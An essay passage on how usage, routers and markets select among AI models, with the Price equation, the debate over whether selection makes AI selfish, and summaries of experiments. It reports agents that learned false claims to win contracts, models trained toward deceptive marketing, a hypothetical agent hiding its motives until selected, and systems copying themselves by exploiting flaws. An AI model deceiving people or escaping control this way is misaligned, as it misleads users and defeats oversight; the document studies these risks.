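**Revenue.** Sales help pay for training, so a developer whose models sell well can afford more and larger successors. The amount users spend matters more here than the number of tokens they use. Closed models still accounted for most of the money spent on OpenRouter in April 2026, so the cheap models that gained usage gained much less revenue. Some developers, such as Google and Tencent, can also pay for new models out of their other businesses. And developers can spend revenue on training for any trait. A company that earns more because its model is agreeable could make the next one blunter. The trait carries over only if the company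 repeats its earlier methods or believes that agreeableness brought in the money.

A developer that runs its own model can collect users' conversations and ratings and train the successor on them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems, unlike biological organisms, could inherit traits that their predecessors acquired during their lifetimes. OpenAI cited user feedback when it removed ChatGPT's router for free users, which shows that users' reactions can affect a product, but not that a trait passed from one model to the next through training data. Developers of open models also get less of this data, because other companies often run the models and the developers may never see the queries.

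Developers imitate what works for their rivals. According to Boudry and Friederich, companies often release products that recombine features of earlier ones, including competitors' products, and such copying may be especially common when developers publish their models. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, while vertical transmission runs from parent to offspring. Horizontal transmission can spread a trait well beyond the model that first had it. If one model gains usage by giving short answers, ten rivals might shorten theirs, and brevity would spread even if the original model lost its lead. But the more developers share, the more the lines of descent mix, and Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection then has a weaker effect.

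**Training on outputs.** Dalla Riva (2026) observes in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that text written by models ends up in the training data of later models. Some developers do this deliberately through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. A model's influence on later models through training data depends more on how much of its text people publish or collect than on how much it generates. For example, role-play accounts for much of open models' usage, but a private story is less likely to reach a training set than code in a public repository. Dalla Riva's results about competition between models assume variation, heredity and selection, so they can't show that the market for models has all three.

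Retiring a little-used model saves money and takes its traits out of use, but usage is only one consideration. Demand can delay a withdrawal, as the protest over GPT-4o did, but it doesn't guarantee that a model survives. OpenAI had decided to withdraw GPT-4o even though people still wanted it.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of choosing among models from the effect of redesigning them. In words,

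change in the average trait = effect of shifts in usage + effect of changes between each model and its successor.

In symbols,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Here z is a model's trait, such as its refusal rate, and z̄ is the average over all usage. A model's growth factor w is the usage that it or its successor handles later, divided by the usage it handles now, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Δz is the successor's trait minus the model's own. Cov is the covariance, which is negative if models that refuse more tend to grow more slowly, and E is an average. Both weight each model by its current share of usage. Dividing by w̄ adjusts for overall growth. If every model's usage doubles, w is the same for all of them, so the first term is zero.

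In this invented example, three models divide a market, and each developer then raises the refusal rate by one percentage point in the successor.

| Model | Share now | Growth factor | Share later | Refusal rate | Successor's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The average refusal rate starts at

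0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.072.

The average growth factor is 1. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

(0.045 + 0.018 + 0.005) − 1 × 0.072 = −0.004.

If the models stay the same, the shift in usage lowers the average refusal rate from 0.072 to 0.068. If each model's successor has a refusal rate 0.01 higher, the second term is +0.01, the total change is +0.006, and the average rises to 0.078. Users then meet more refusals than before, even though the model that refuses least gained the most usage. An increase of 0.004 in each successor would have been enough to cancel the effect of the shift in usage.

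Shifts in usage can't push the average refusal rate below the lowest of any available model's. If the models kept their original refusal rates and the same growth factors applied ten times in a row, the average would fall to about 0.031. With more rounds, it would approach 0.02, model C's rate, but it could go lower only if a developer built a model that refused even less.

The basic equation also assumes that every later model has a predecessor. Suppose a new model with a refusal rate of 0.02 takes 20% of usage, and the three original models, unchanged, split the rest in the proportions 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The average refusal rate becomes 0.8 × 0.068 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.058. The new model has a larger effect than the shift among existing models, but neither of the equation's two terms includes it. This matters on OpenRouter, where a new model can take first place within days.

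A router can account for only part of the first term. If a router moved all its traffic from model A to model C, the average refusal rate would fall by 0.08 times its share of usage. OpenRouter's own routers handled about 0.36% of its tokens in June 2026, so they could lower the average by at most 0.03 percentage points. A router with 20% of usage could lower it by up to 1.6 points.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes a similar division for a future in which AI systems design their successors. People would still set the systems' fitness by deciding which ones receive computing power, so they would control the first term of the Price equation. They would not control the second, because the systems themselves would determine what their descendants are like. Routing is closer to the opposite case, because software decides part of the first term while developers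 control the second.

The same paper cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that average fitness always rises if there is no mutation. In the three-model example, the average growth factor would rise from 1 to 1.0175 in the next period if each model's growth factor stayed the same. But fitness here means only the ability to attract usage, so the average would rise in the same way if customers chose models for their flattery.

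### Direct reward, correlated traits and neutral traits

The Price equation is an accounting rule, so a negative covariance doesn't show that anyone wanted fewer refusals. Usage may have shifted because choosers penalised refusals, because they rewarded something correlated with fewer refusals, or for reasons unrelated to either. Low prices alone could produce the same pattern, as in the next example, where cheap models gain usage and expensive ones lose it whatever their refusal rates.

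| Model | Share before | Growth factor | Share after | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, seldom refuses | 40% | 1.2 | 48% | 2% |
| Cheap, often refuses | 10% | 1.2 | 12% | 10% |
| Expensive, seldom refuses | 10% | 0.8 | 8% | 2% |
| Expensive, often refuses | 40% | 0.8 | 32% | 10% |

The average refusal rate falls from 6.0% to 5.5%, but only because most usage of cheap models went to one that seldom refuses. Refusal is a correlated trait here, because at any given price, models that refuse often grow just as fast as the others. If choosers had penalised refusals directly, those models would have grown more slowly than others at the same price and quality.

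The correlation in the table comes from which models happen to be on sale, and one developer could weaken it by releasing a popular cheap model that often refuses. Other correlations come from how models work. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses "correlated traits" for traits that change together because they share a mechanism, such as token use and accuracy in its simulated market. It also cites studies in which training on insecure code made models behave badly in unrelated tasks, and training for human approval led models to flatter people at the expense of accuracy. This kind of correlation is harder to remove because a developer who trains a successor for the rewarded trait may unintentionally change the other.

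A trait is neutral if neither it nor anything correlated with it affects which models get chosen. Its average can still change by chance, especially when a few customers account for much of the usage. Suppose one app supplies 10% of all queries, and its developer picks between models A and C for reasons that have nothing to do with refusals. Moving from A to C would lower the average refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points, twice the effect of the usage shift in the three-model example. To distinguish chance from selection, a researcher would check whether the change is larger than random choices by customers of the same sizes would usually produce.

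A model's values, such as its readiness to obey, contradict or protect people, can belong in any of these groups:

- They come under direct reward when the score responds to them. A router trained on Chatbot Arena votes would probably penalise caution, for example, while one with a penalty for harmful answers would reward it.
- They are correlated traits when they go together with price, speed or quality. Low prices helped Chinese models gain share on OpenRouter, and any values those models have in common gained usage too, whether or not customers wanted them.
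- They are neutral when the work never brings them out. A model's views on capital punishment are unlikely to affect how well it extracts totals from invoices.

The same value can also belong in different groups for different kinds of traffic. Willingness to contradict a user might help a model in programming, where a test can show who was right. It might reduce the number of queries the model gets in personal advice if users rate the replies, and make no difference in translation.

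### The argument that selection will make AI selfish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI agents. Agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing power, and later ones retain features of earlier ones. Those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace people and other agents. Competition between companies and countries speeds this up, because those who control their AI more tightly may lose to rivals who don't.

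Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and that cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between individuals who can return favours. He doubts that those circumstances would hold between people and much more capable AI systems, so he expects competition to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

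Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the three conditions, but they reject the conclusion. In their view, the argument uses "natural selection" in two different senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more offspring, including dog breeding, but selfishness is the usual result only when nobody guides the process. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing.

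They therefore compare AI to a domesticated species, which biologists usually define as one whose reproduction people control. People decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, and will probably reject systems that show signs of selfishness. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could want lethal AI, just as some breeders want aggressive dogs.

Boudry and Friederich answer the objection that no single company controls a market by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer despite economic competition. Airlines that neglected safety could lose passengers and face lawsuits, and regulators set standards. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its developers understand it less well, which makes regulation harder. But they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

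Hendrycks also considers a deceptive agent that works out how people select AI systems and hides its real motives until it has been selected. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent might do this, but argue that the scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting. They do accept his warning that the result could be very dangerous if AI systems could copy themselves freely and compete for computing power and money.

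Other writers doubt that selfishness is the main issue. Ramsey and Tao (2026) titled their paper *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats selection pressure as one of the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Pilgrim and colleagues cite that report when they ask whether making each model behave well is enough to control systems in use. These concerns apply more directly to routing, since a router could spread flattery or false confidence even if no model has an interest in its own survival.

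### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange over evolvable AI

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the dispute with a paper on what they call evolvable AI. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes controls on replication and selection pressures that discourage deception.

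Boudry answered that current methods belong in the breeder category. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage, even when a developer uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve prompts or whole models. But in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he agrees with the three researchers that evolutionary thinking would improve a debate that focuses too much on when AI reaches human-level intelligence.

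*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that human control is not enough, because as systems grow more complex, people can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. The paper also argues that there is a trade-off between a system's usefulness and people's ability to control it. If so, developers who select for usefulness would tend to get systems that are harder to control, which would make controllability a correlated trait.

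They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They want regulation now, rather than after the danger becomes obvious, because some experts fear the collapse of society.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that until recently breeders judged animals only by outward traits, knowing nothing about the underlying genetics. He grants that selecting this way carries risks, but does not accept that it makes selection blind. He also objects to regulating on the basis of worst cases alone, because restrictions have downsides too, as he thinks opposition to nuclear power has shown. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

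The claim by Boudry that matters most for routing is that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring if the patterns fool predators, so genes for those patterns spread. By contrast, Boudry thinks a language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems that face threats to their survival.

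### Which of these claims apply to routers

These claims are about AI development and markets in general, and they apply only partly to routers. Routers reward low prices and try to reward accuracy, two of the three traits that Hendrycks expects to spread. None of the scoring rules described earlier rewards the third, self-preservation, and a model wouldn't receive more queries by resisting shutdown.

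A router that learns from users' reactions supplies part of the feedback that Boudry finds missing. If people give high ratings to a confident but false answer, the router sends similar queries to the same model, so the model gets used more because it misled people. This changes how much false confidence users meet, but the model's weights stay the same, so it doesn't become more prone to false confidence. The feedback is complete only if the extra usage leads a developer, through one of the channels described above, to build a successor with the same tendency.

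Routing is a form of domestication by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because operators choose the roster and the scoring rule. It often resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without intending the result. An operator who selects on price and votes may also be selecting for agreeable models without knowing it. The comparison with aviation is less reassuring for routing than for the market as a whole, because passengers know which airline they flew with and hear about crashes. Someone using a routed product may not know which model gave a bad answer, so they can't avoid that model next time.

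The concern about outward tests applies especially to routers, because operators compare models on samples of queries. Suppose a model fails badly on one query in 100,000. A test of 10,000 queries would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If a router then sent the model a million similar queries a day, it would fail badly about ten times a day. This risk comes from the sample size and would exist even if no trait passed to later models.

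*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when an environment copies whatever behaviour it rewards. In its example, every copy of an agent faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Copies that choose the rewarded option multiply, and the rest leave no descendants.

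A copy has the best chance of success, 80%, if it always completes the task. But if every copy does this, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though this lowers each copy's average chance of success to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the environment rewards only completion, the line grows fastest when no copy follows the rule.

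For routing, this suggests that a score based only on completed tasks would favour models that put the task before the rules. A later change in the score could then hurt those models badly. Routers are usually less severe than the environment in the example, because a model that loses some queries can keep others and its developer can revise it. Brennan and colleagues note that the best division can change when failure no longer eliminates every copy, and they stress that selection produces good conduct only if the environment rewards it.

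Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A router's operator could start by testing each model for a trait such as flattery and recording its usage every month. The Price equation would show how much of any change in flattery came from shifts in usage and how much from new versions. Comparing models of equal price and quality would help show whether flattery itself led the router to use a model more. To find out whether the router had influenced the new versions, researchers would also need to know why developers made them as they did.

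## What happens when developers and agents adapt to being chosen?

Agents and models change when they are rewarded for being chosen, and in several experiments traits that weren't rewarded changed too. All of these experiments used simulated markets or audiences, and none connected a commercial router to a developer's training. Developers can also adapt by changing a model's price, its speed or their claims about its quality, without altering the model itself. Research on those choices is mostly mathematical.

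### A trait that nobody priced

Pilgrim and colleagues built a small market in which agents competed without knowing it. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a query. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

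Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the token market, every token an agent wrote cost 1 unit and errors were free. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet write an altered version of its prompt. Neither the agents nor Sonnet had access to the payment rule or the results, so no agent could plan for the market.

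A third, neutral condition had no payments. In it, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors, to show how rewriting changes the prompts without selection. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
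| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At the start, the average agent lost about as much in the accuracy market (215 units a round) as in the token market (209). Breaking even required getting 80% of answers right in the accuracy market and writing no more than 100 tokens in the token market. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so agents there still had an incentive to write less.

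Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents had to write out their work to get answers right. The researchers had switched off Sonnet's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only in its visible answer. Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from the model and not from either market. Biologists call such traits correlated traits. The evolved prompts reflect this link. Survivors of the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market had instructions to double-check their work.

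Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which changes how large the two effects look. Sonnet may have caused this rise by tending to make instructions more careful whenever it rewrites them, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Compared with the neutral agents' final score, paying for accuracy added 27 points and charging for tokens removed 57. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the other three changes to selection, but not the change in token use in the accuracy market, because token use there was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition.

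Selection also removed most of the original variety in the token market. In eight of the market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Any other quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread too.

A market that charged for both errors and tokens might have avoided the collapse. Pilgrim and colleagues leave that test for later, but their final averages allow a rough estimate of how large the fine for an error would need to be. Agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens than those in the token market, and their accuracy was 84 percentage points higher. At 1 unit per token, working the problem out would be worthwhile if the fine exceeded 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. An operator who sets a router's cost penalty has to make the same kind of tradeoff.

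The experiment can't show how trained models or their values would change, because the model's weights stayed the same. A developer could train a model to solve the problems in fewer tokens, or give it a calculator, and either would weaken the correlation. Arithmetic also doesn't involve honesty, obedience or concern for the user. The researchers used a single model and designed the market to meet the conditions for natural selection, so the results don't show how often real markets meet them. Customers who checked the answers would soon drop a service that was right 10% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this for tasks that people verify, but point out that in some fields nobody can check the work, or nobody does.

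### Competing for an audience or a contract

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer to what a developer does, because they retrained the models themselves. They had two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each read the messages and chose one.

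El and Zou tried two training methods. In the simpler one, the model learned to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. In the other, it also learned to predict what each member of the audience thought of the messages. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each job and had GPT-4o check every message against the original facts. The table shows some results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

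| Model and job | Win rate against the untrained model | Behaviour GPT-4o looked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
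| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful acts. Unwanted behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both methods, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell with both methods.

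Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen misrepresented products 40% more often after training, which is about four more misleading pitches per thousand. The paper's abstract links a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's win rate was 6.3 points above even under the simpler method, with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and 5.9 points above even under the other, with a 14.0% rise.

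Misleading the audience didn't always help a model win. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its win rate stayed at almost exactly 50%, so some of the increase may be a side effect of training rather than something the audience rewarded. In one check, people shared the simulated audience's preference, choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

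A developer who trained a model on votes like those from Chatbot Arena would follow a procedure similar to El and Zou's. The important assumption is that the audience judges only the messages. El and Zou's simulated customers could not look up the product, so the model faced no penalty for false claims.

Agents can also adapt without training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, each with a client's request and a private profile of each bidder's real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, who chose a winner from the bidders' public statements, and an auditor, who could see the private profiles and count false claims. The bidders ran on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Max. After a session, an agent adapted by working out why it had won or lost and rewriting its own instructions.

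In the setting that allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after this revision, and its statements contained more false claims. GPT-5's win rate reached 46%. The agents' abilities had not changed, so they won the extra contracts by presenting themselves differently. Some agents had guidance to prefer honest strategies when reviewing a session. Ying and colleagues report that those strategies often failed in new scenarios, while deceptive ones still worked.

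They conclude that deception arises as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that alternatives cannot displace once most competitors use it. Their design doesn't test for that, because each agent revised its instructions only once. Competition didn't create the dishonesty. Even before any revision, and with no mention of deception in their instructions, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-statement sessions. Lying more often also helped little by itself. When GPT-5 had explicit permission to deceive, the proportion of its turns with false claims rose from 64% to 78%, but the share of contracts it won rose only from 6% to 8%. Revision did improve how well the agents persuaded the client.

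Like this client, a cascade that relies on a model's stated confidence has only the model's own claim to go on. A router that records whether the work succeeded is harder to fool this way.

### When users copy whatever worked

People often choose a tool because it served someone else well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user's setup combined one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with an instruction to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models had written 9,216 strategies in advance, first in plain language and then as code, so the simulation could run without calling a model for every move.

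The assistants played three games in which selfish choices benefit the individual but hurt the group. In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and splits the total equally among the players. A contributor gets back half a unit for each unit given in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster, and in the common resource game, heavy use destroys the supply.

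After each round of games, every user compared results with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% if their results were equal, and rose to 73% if the other user had the best possible result and the first had the worst. Willis and colleagues repeated this for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Welfare in the table ranges from 0% (the worst possible total result) to 100% (the best).

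| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups protected cooperation in two of the games because, by chance, some contained only cooperative assistants. These assistants did very well, so others imitated them. Large groups were too rarely made up entirely of cooperative assistants for this to protect cooperation.

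Imitation also moved users between models. In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction ended with 9% of users when groups had 4 members and 65% when they had 64. The models' ability was the same in both cases, but the selfish strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote earned more than other strategies in large groups. Its share of users therefore depended on its selfish disposition and the group size.

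The simulation assumes that users can see how well others are doing and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. The assistants can't communicate or recognise one another, which removes reputation as a reason to cooperate. Willis and colleagues treat the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Selection doesn't always reduce cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents passed strategies down over ten generations, and cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among those built on GPT-4o.

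If people instead copy the models that score best on tests of good behaviour, the outcome depends on the tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this with a simulation that contains no language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", each with one number for its effect on the test score and another for its real value to the world. A deceptive belief raises the score but does harm. The simulation makes more copies of models with higher scores.

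Let ρ be the correlation between the two numbers, so that ρ = 1 means a perfect test. In the basic version, the expected fraction of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

That figure is 25% when the test score is unrelated to real value and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. After selection, 35% of the beliefs in the surviving models were deceptive with a useless test, and none were with a perfect one. Selecting more strongly on the score barely changed the deceptive fraction, which stayed between 19% and 21% at every strength Eicher tried. This suggests that an operator who adds a safety score to a router would gain more from improving the score than from raising its weight.

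In a version with separate groups of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, 10% of beliefs were drawn from the deceptive group, but 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may not explain the whole increase, because the final count also includes any belief from the neutral group that happens to do slight harm and score slightly well.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs, on its own, reduced the models' real value. A test that became steadily better at detecting real value lowered the deceptive fraction by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered average test scores. Combining both remedies with random changes to the models' beliefs lowered the deceptive fraction by 8.7 points and raised real value, with no significant loss in test scores.

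These results rest on the assumption that high-scoring models attract more usage and so leave more descendants. Developers can break that link, for example by training a successor on different data. The beliefs are also treated as independent of one another, with fixed values, while a real model's tendencies interact.

### Setting a price when customers can move

A company can gain usage by changing its price and leaving the model alone. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, studied how one company should set its price when customers divide their tokens among competitors. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the others respond. Here the company sets a price, and customers then choose how many tokens to send to each seller. For a customer, the cost of a seller is

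price + penalty for congestion + penalty for delay − perceived value.

Congestion is a seller's total traffic divided by its capacity. A low price therefore attracts customers until the service is too slow to attract more. Guo and colleagues prove that customers' choices settle into exactly one pattern for any set of prices, so the company can predict the result of each price and choose the most profitable one.

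Suppose many small customers divide 100 units of traffic between two equally good sellers, each with a capacity of 100. Delay is the same for both, and the rival charges $1 per unit. If the first company charges p, customers are indifferent between the two when

p + x/100 = 1 + (100 − x)/100,

where x is the first company's traffic. This gives x = 50 × (2 − p). At $1 the company gets 50 units and earns $50. At $0.80 it gets 60 units but earns only $48, so a price cut increases its share and reduces its revenue.

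If customers come to value the company's model $0.40 more per unit, traffic becomes x = 50 × (2.4 − p), and the best price rises to $1.20. The company then sells 60 units and earns $72. It has raised its price by 20% and gained share, a combination that Guo and colleagues also describe.

One study estimated customers' preferences from three months of OpenRouter data on 20 popular AI models and 20 apps, treating each app as one customer. For coding apps, the fitted statistical model explained about 90% of the variation in traffic. But the study used simulated values for some of the delay figures, and it assumed that a company maximises price times traffic, without subtracting the cost of running its AI model. It also assumed that rivals keep their prices fixed, whereas real competitors could respond.

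This kind of market rewards low prices, speed, spare capacity and perceived value. Nobody reports quality, so misreporting it isn't an issue. Perceived value is whatever makes customers choose a model after accounting for price and speed. A company could raise it with more accurate answers, but also with a stronger brand or a style people like.

### Free launches

Setting the price to zero is the most extreme version of this strategy. In the two-seller example, the company would get all 100 units but earn nothing. If it later returned to $1, it would fall back to 50 units, unless the free period had made people value the model more or made it inconvenient to leave.

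Free offers helped both xAI and Ox Alpha reach the top of OpenRouter's rankings, but neither stayed there. The rankings don't show what either developer wanted, and rival releases could also explain xAI's decline.

A free launch like Ox Alpha's can be expensive. Ox Alpha processed 17.5 trillion tokens in a week. At a hypothetical running cost of $0.10 per million tokens, giving those away would cost $1.75 million. If the developer later charged $0.20 per million, it would have to sell 17.5 trillion tokens more than it otherwise would have to earn the money back. A free launch therefore needs a lasting benefit, such as customers who stay, attention from a public ranking, or conversations that the developer can use for training.

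Whether customers stay after a free period depends partly on whether a developer or a router chooses the model. A developer who has written the model's name into an app may leave it there. A router that compares live prices would recalculate the model's score as soon as its price changed. At λ = 2.5 per dollar, a model that normally costs $0.004 per query scores 0.01 higher while it is free and loses that gain when the price returns. OpenRouter's popularity routing ranked models by spending, so free usage would not have raised a model's position there, although it counted fully in the public rankings by tokens.

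### When slower answers save the company money

A seller of subscriptions has different incentives, because its customers pay the same however much they use. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) analyses a company that routes each task to either a standard model or a slower reasoning model. If an answer fails, the user can try again or give up. Each attempt costs the company money and takes up the user's time. If the user gives up, the company bears a penalty P, the future revenue it expects to lose because some dissatisfied users cancel.

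Suppose a solved task is worth $1 to the user, and the two models have the following properties.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the task per attempt | 50% | 90% |
| Company's cost per attempt | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Cost of the user's waiting time per attempt | $0.10 | $0.135 |
| Company's cost per solved task | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| Cost of waiting per solved task | $0.20 | $0.15 |

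The last two rows divide the cost per attempt by the chance of success. An attempt with either model is worth more to the user than the wait, so the user keeps trying until the task is solved. The standard model saves the company money, but the user would be better off with the reasoning model. Their interests coincide only if the same model has both the lower cost and the lower waiting cost per solved task.

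Slowing both models down can save the company even more. If the wait for each attempt costs the user more than the attempt is worth on average, the user gives up after the first failure. With the standard model, the company then pays for one attempt and bears the penalty half the time:

$0.02 + 0.5 × P.

If P is $0.02, this comes to $0.03, less than the $0.04 it costs to let the user keep trying. If P is $0.06, it comes to $0.05, so slowing the service loses money. Mahmood shows that deliberate delay can save the company money whenever the penalty is below its lowest cost per solved task. In this example, the standard model would have to answer more than five times as slowly to drive users away, so the delay would be easy to notice.

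In this analysis, cascades are seldom the cheapest choice for the company. One exception is when users find the reasoning model worth the wait but not the standard model alone. The company may then pass failed tasks to the reasoning model just often enough to keep users from leaving.

Mahmood offers no evidence that any company slows its answers on purpose. The analysis also assumes that users know how the company routes tasks and how often each model succeeds, which they usually don't. If WIRED's source is right that slow answers reduced ChatGPT's daily users, OpenAI had reason to treat lost users as expensive, in which case deliberate delay would not be profitable. Mahmood suggests that companies could also offer guarantees or let users choose a model themselves.

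This arrangement rewards models that cost the company less per solved task, without requiring anyone to report anything. A company that charges by the token has less reason to discourage retries, because it earns money on each one.

### Paying developers to predict their own quality

An ordinary router has to estimate how well each model will do, although the developers probably know more about their own models. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, propose asking them. For each query, every seller reports its chance of giving an acceptable answer and its cost. The router computes

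value of a good answer × reported chance − reported cost

and picks the seller with the highest positive score. After the answer arrives, an evaluator accepts or rejects it. The winner receives the value of a good answer if the evaluator accepts it and nothing if not, minus the runner-up's score in either case.

Suppose a good answer is worth $0.10. Seller A has a 90% chance of acceptance and a cost of $0.01, so its honest score is $0.080. Seller B has a 70% chance and a cost of $0.002, so its honest score is $0.068. A wins and receives $0.032 if its answer passes, but pays $0.068 if it fails. On average, A makes a profit of $0.012 per query, which is the gap between the two scores.

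If B claims a 90% chance, its score rises to $0.088 and it wins. But its answers still pass only 70% of the time, so its average payment is 0.7 × $0.10 − $0.080 = −$0.010, and after covering its own cost it loses $0.012 per query. A wouldn't gain by understating its chances either, because it could lose profitable queries. Honest bidding is therefore each seller's best strategy, whatever the others do.

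The guarantee covers only the overall score, so a seller could overstate its chance and its cost by offsetting amounts without changing the result. The guarantee also assumes that a seller learns nothing about its own chances from rivals' bids. A seller that does learn something may gain by misreporting, but Chen and colleagues show that the possible gain is small when the information is weak.

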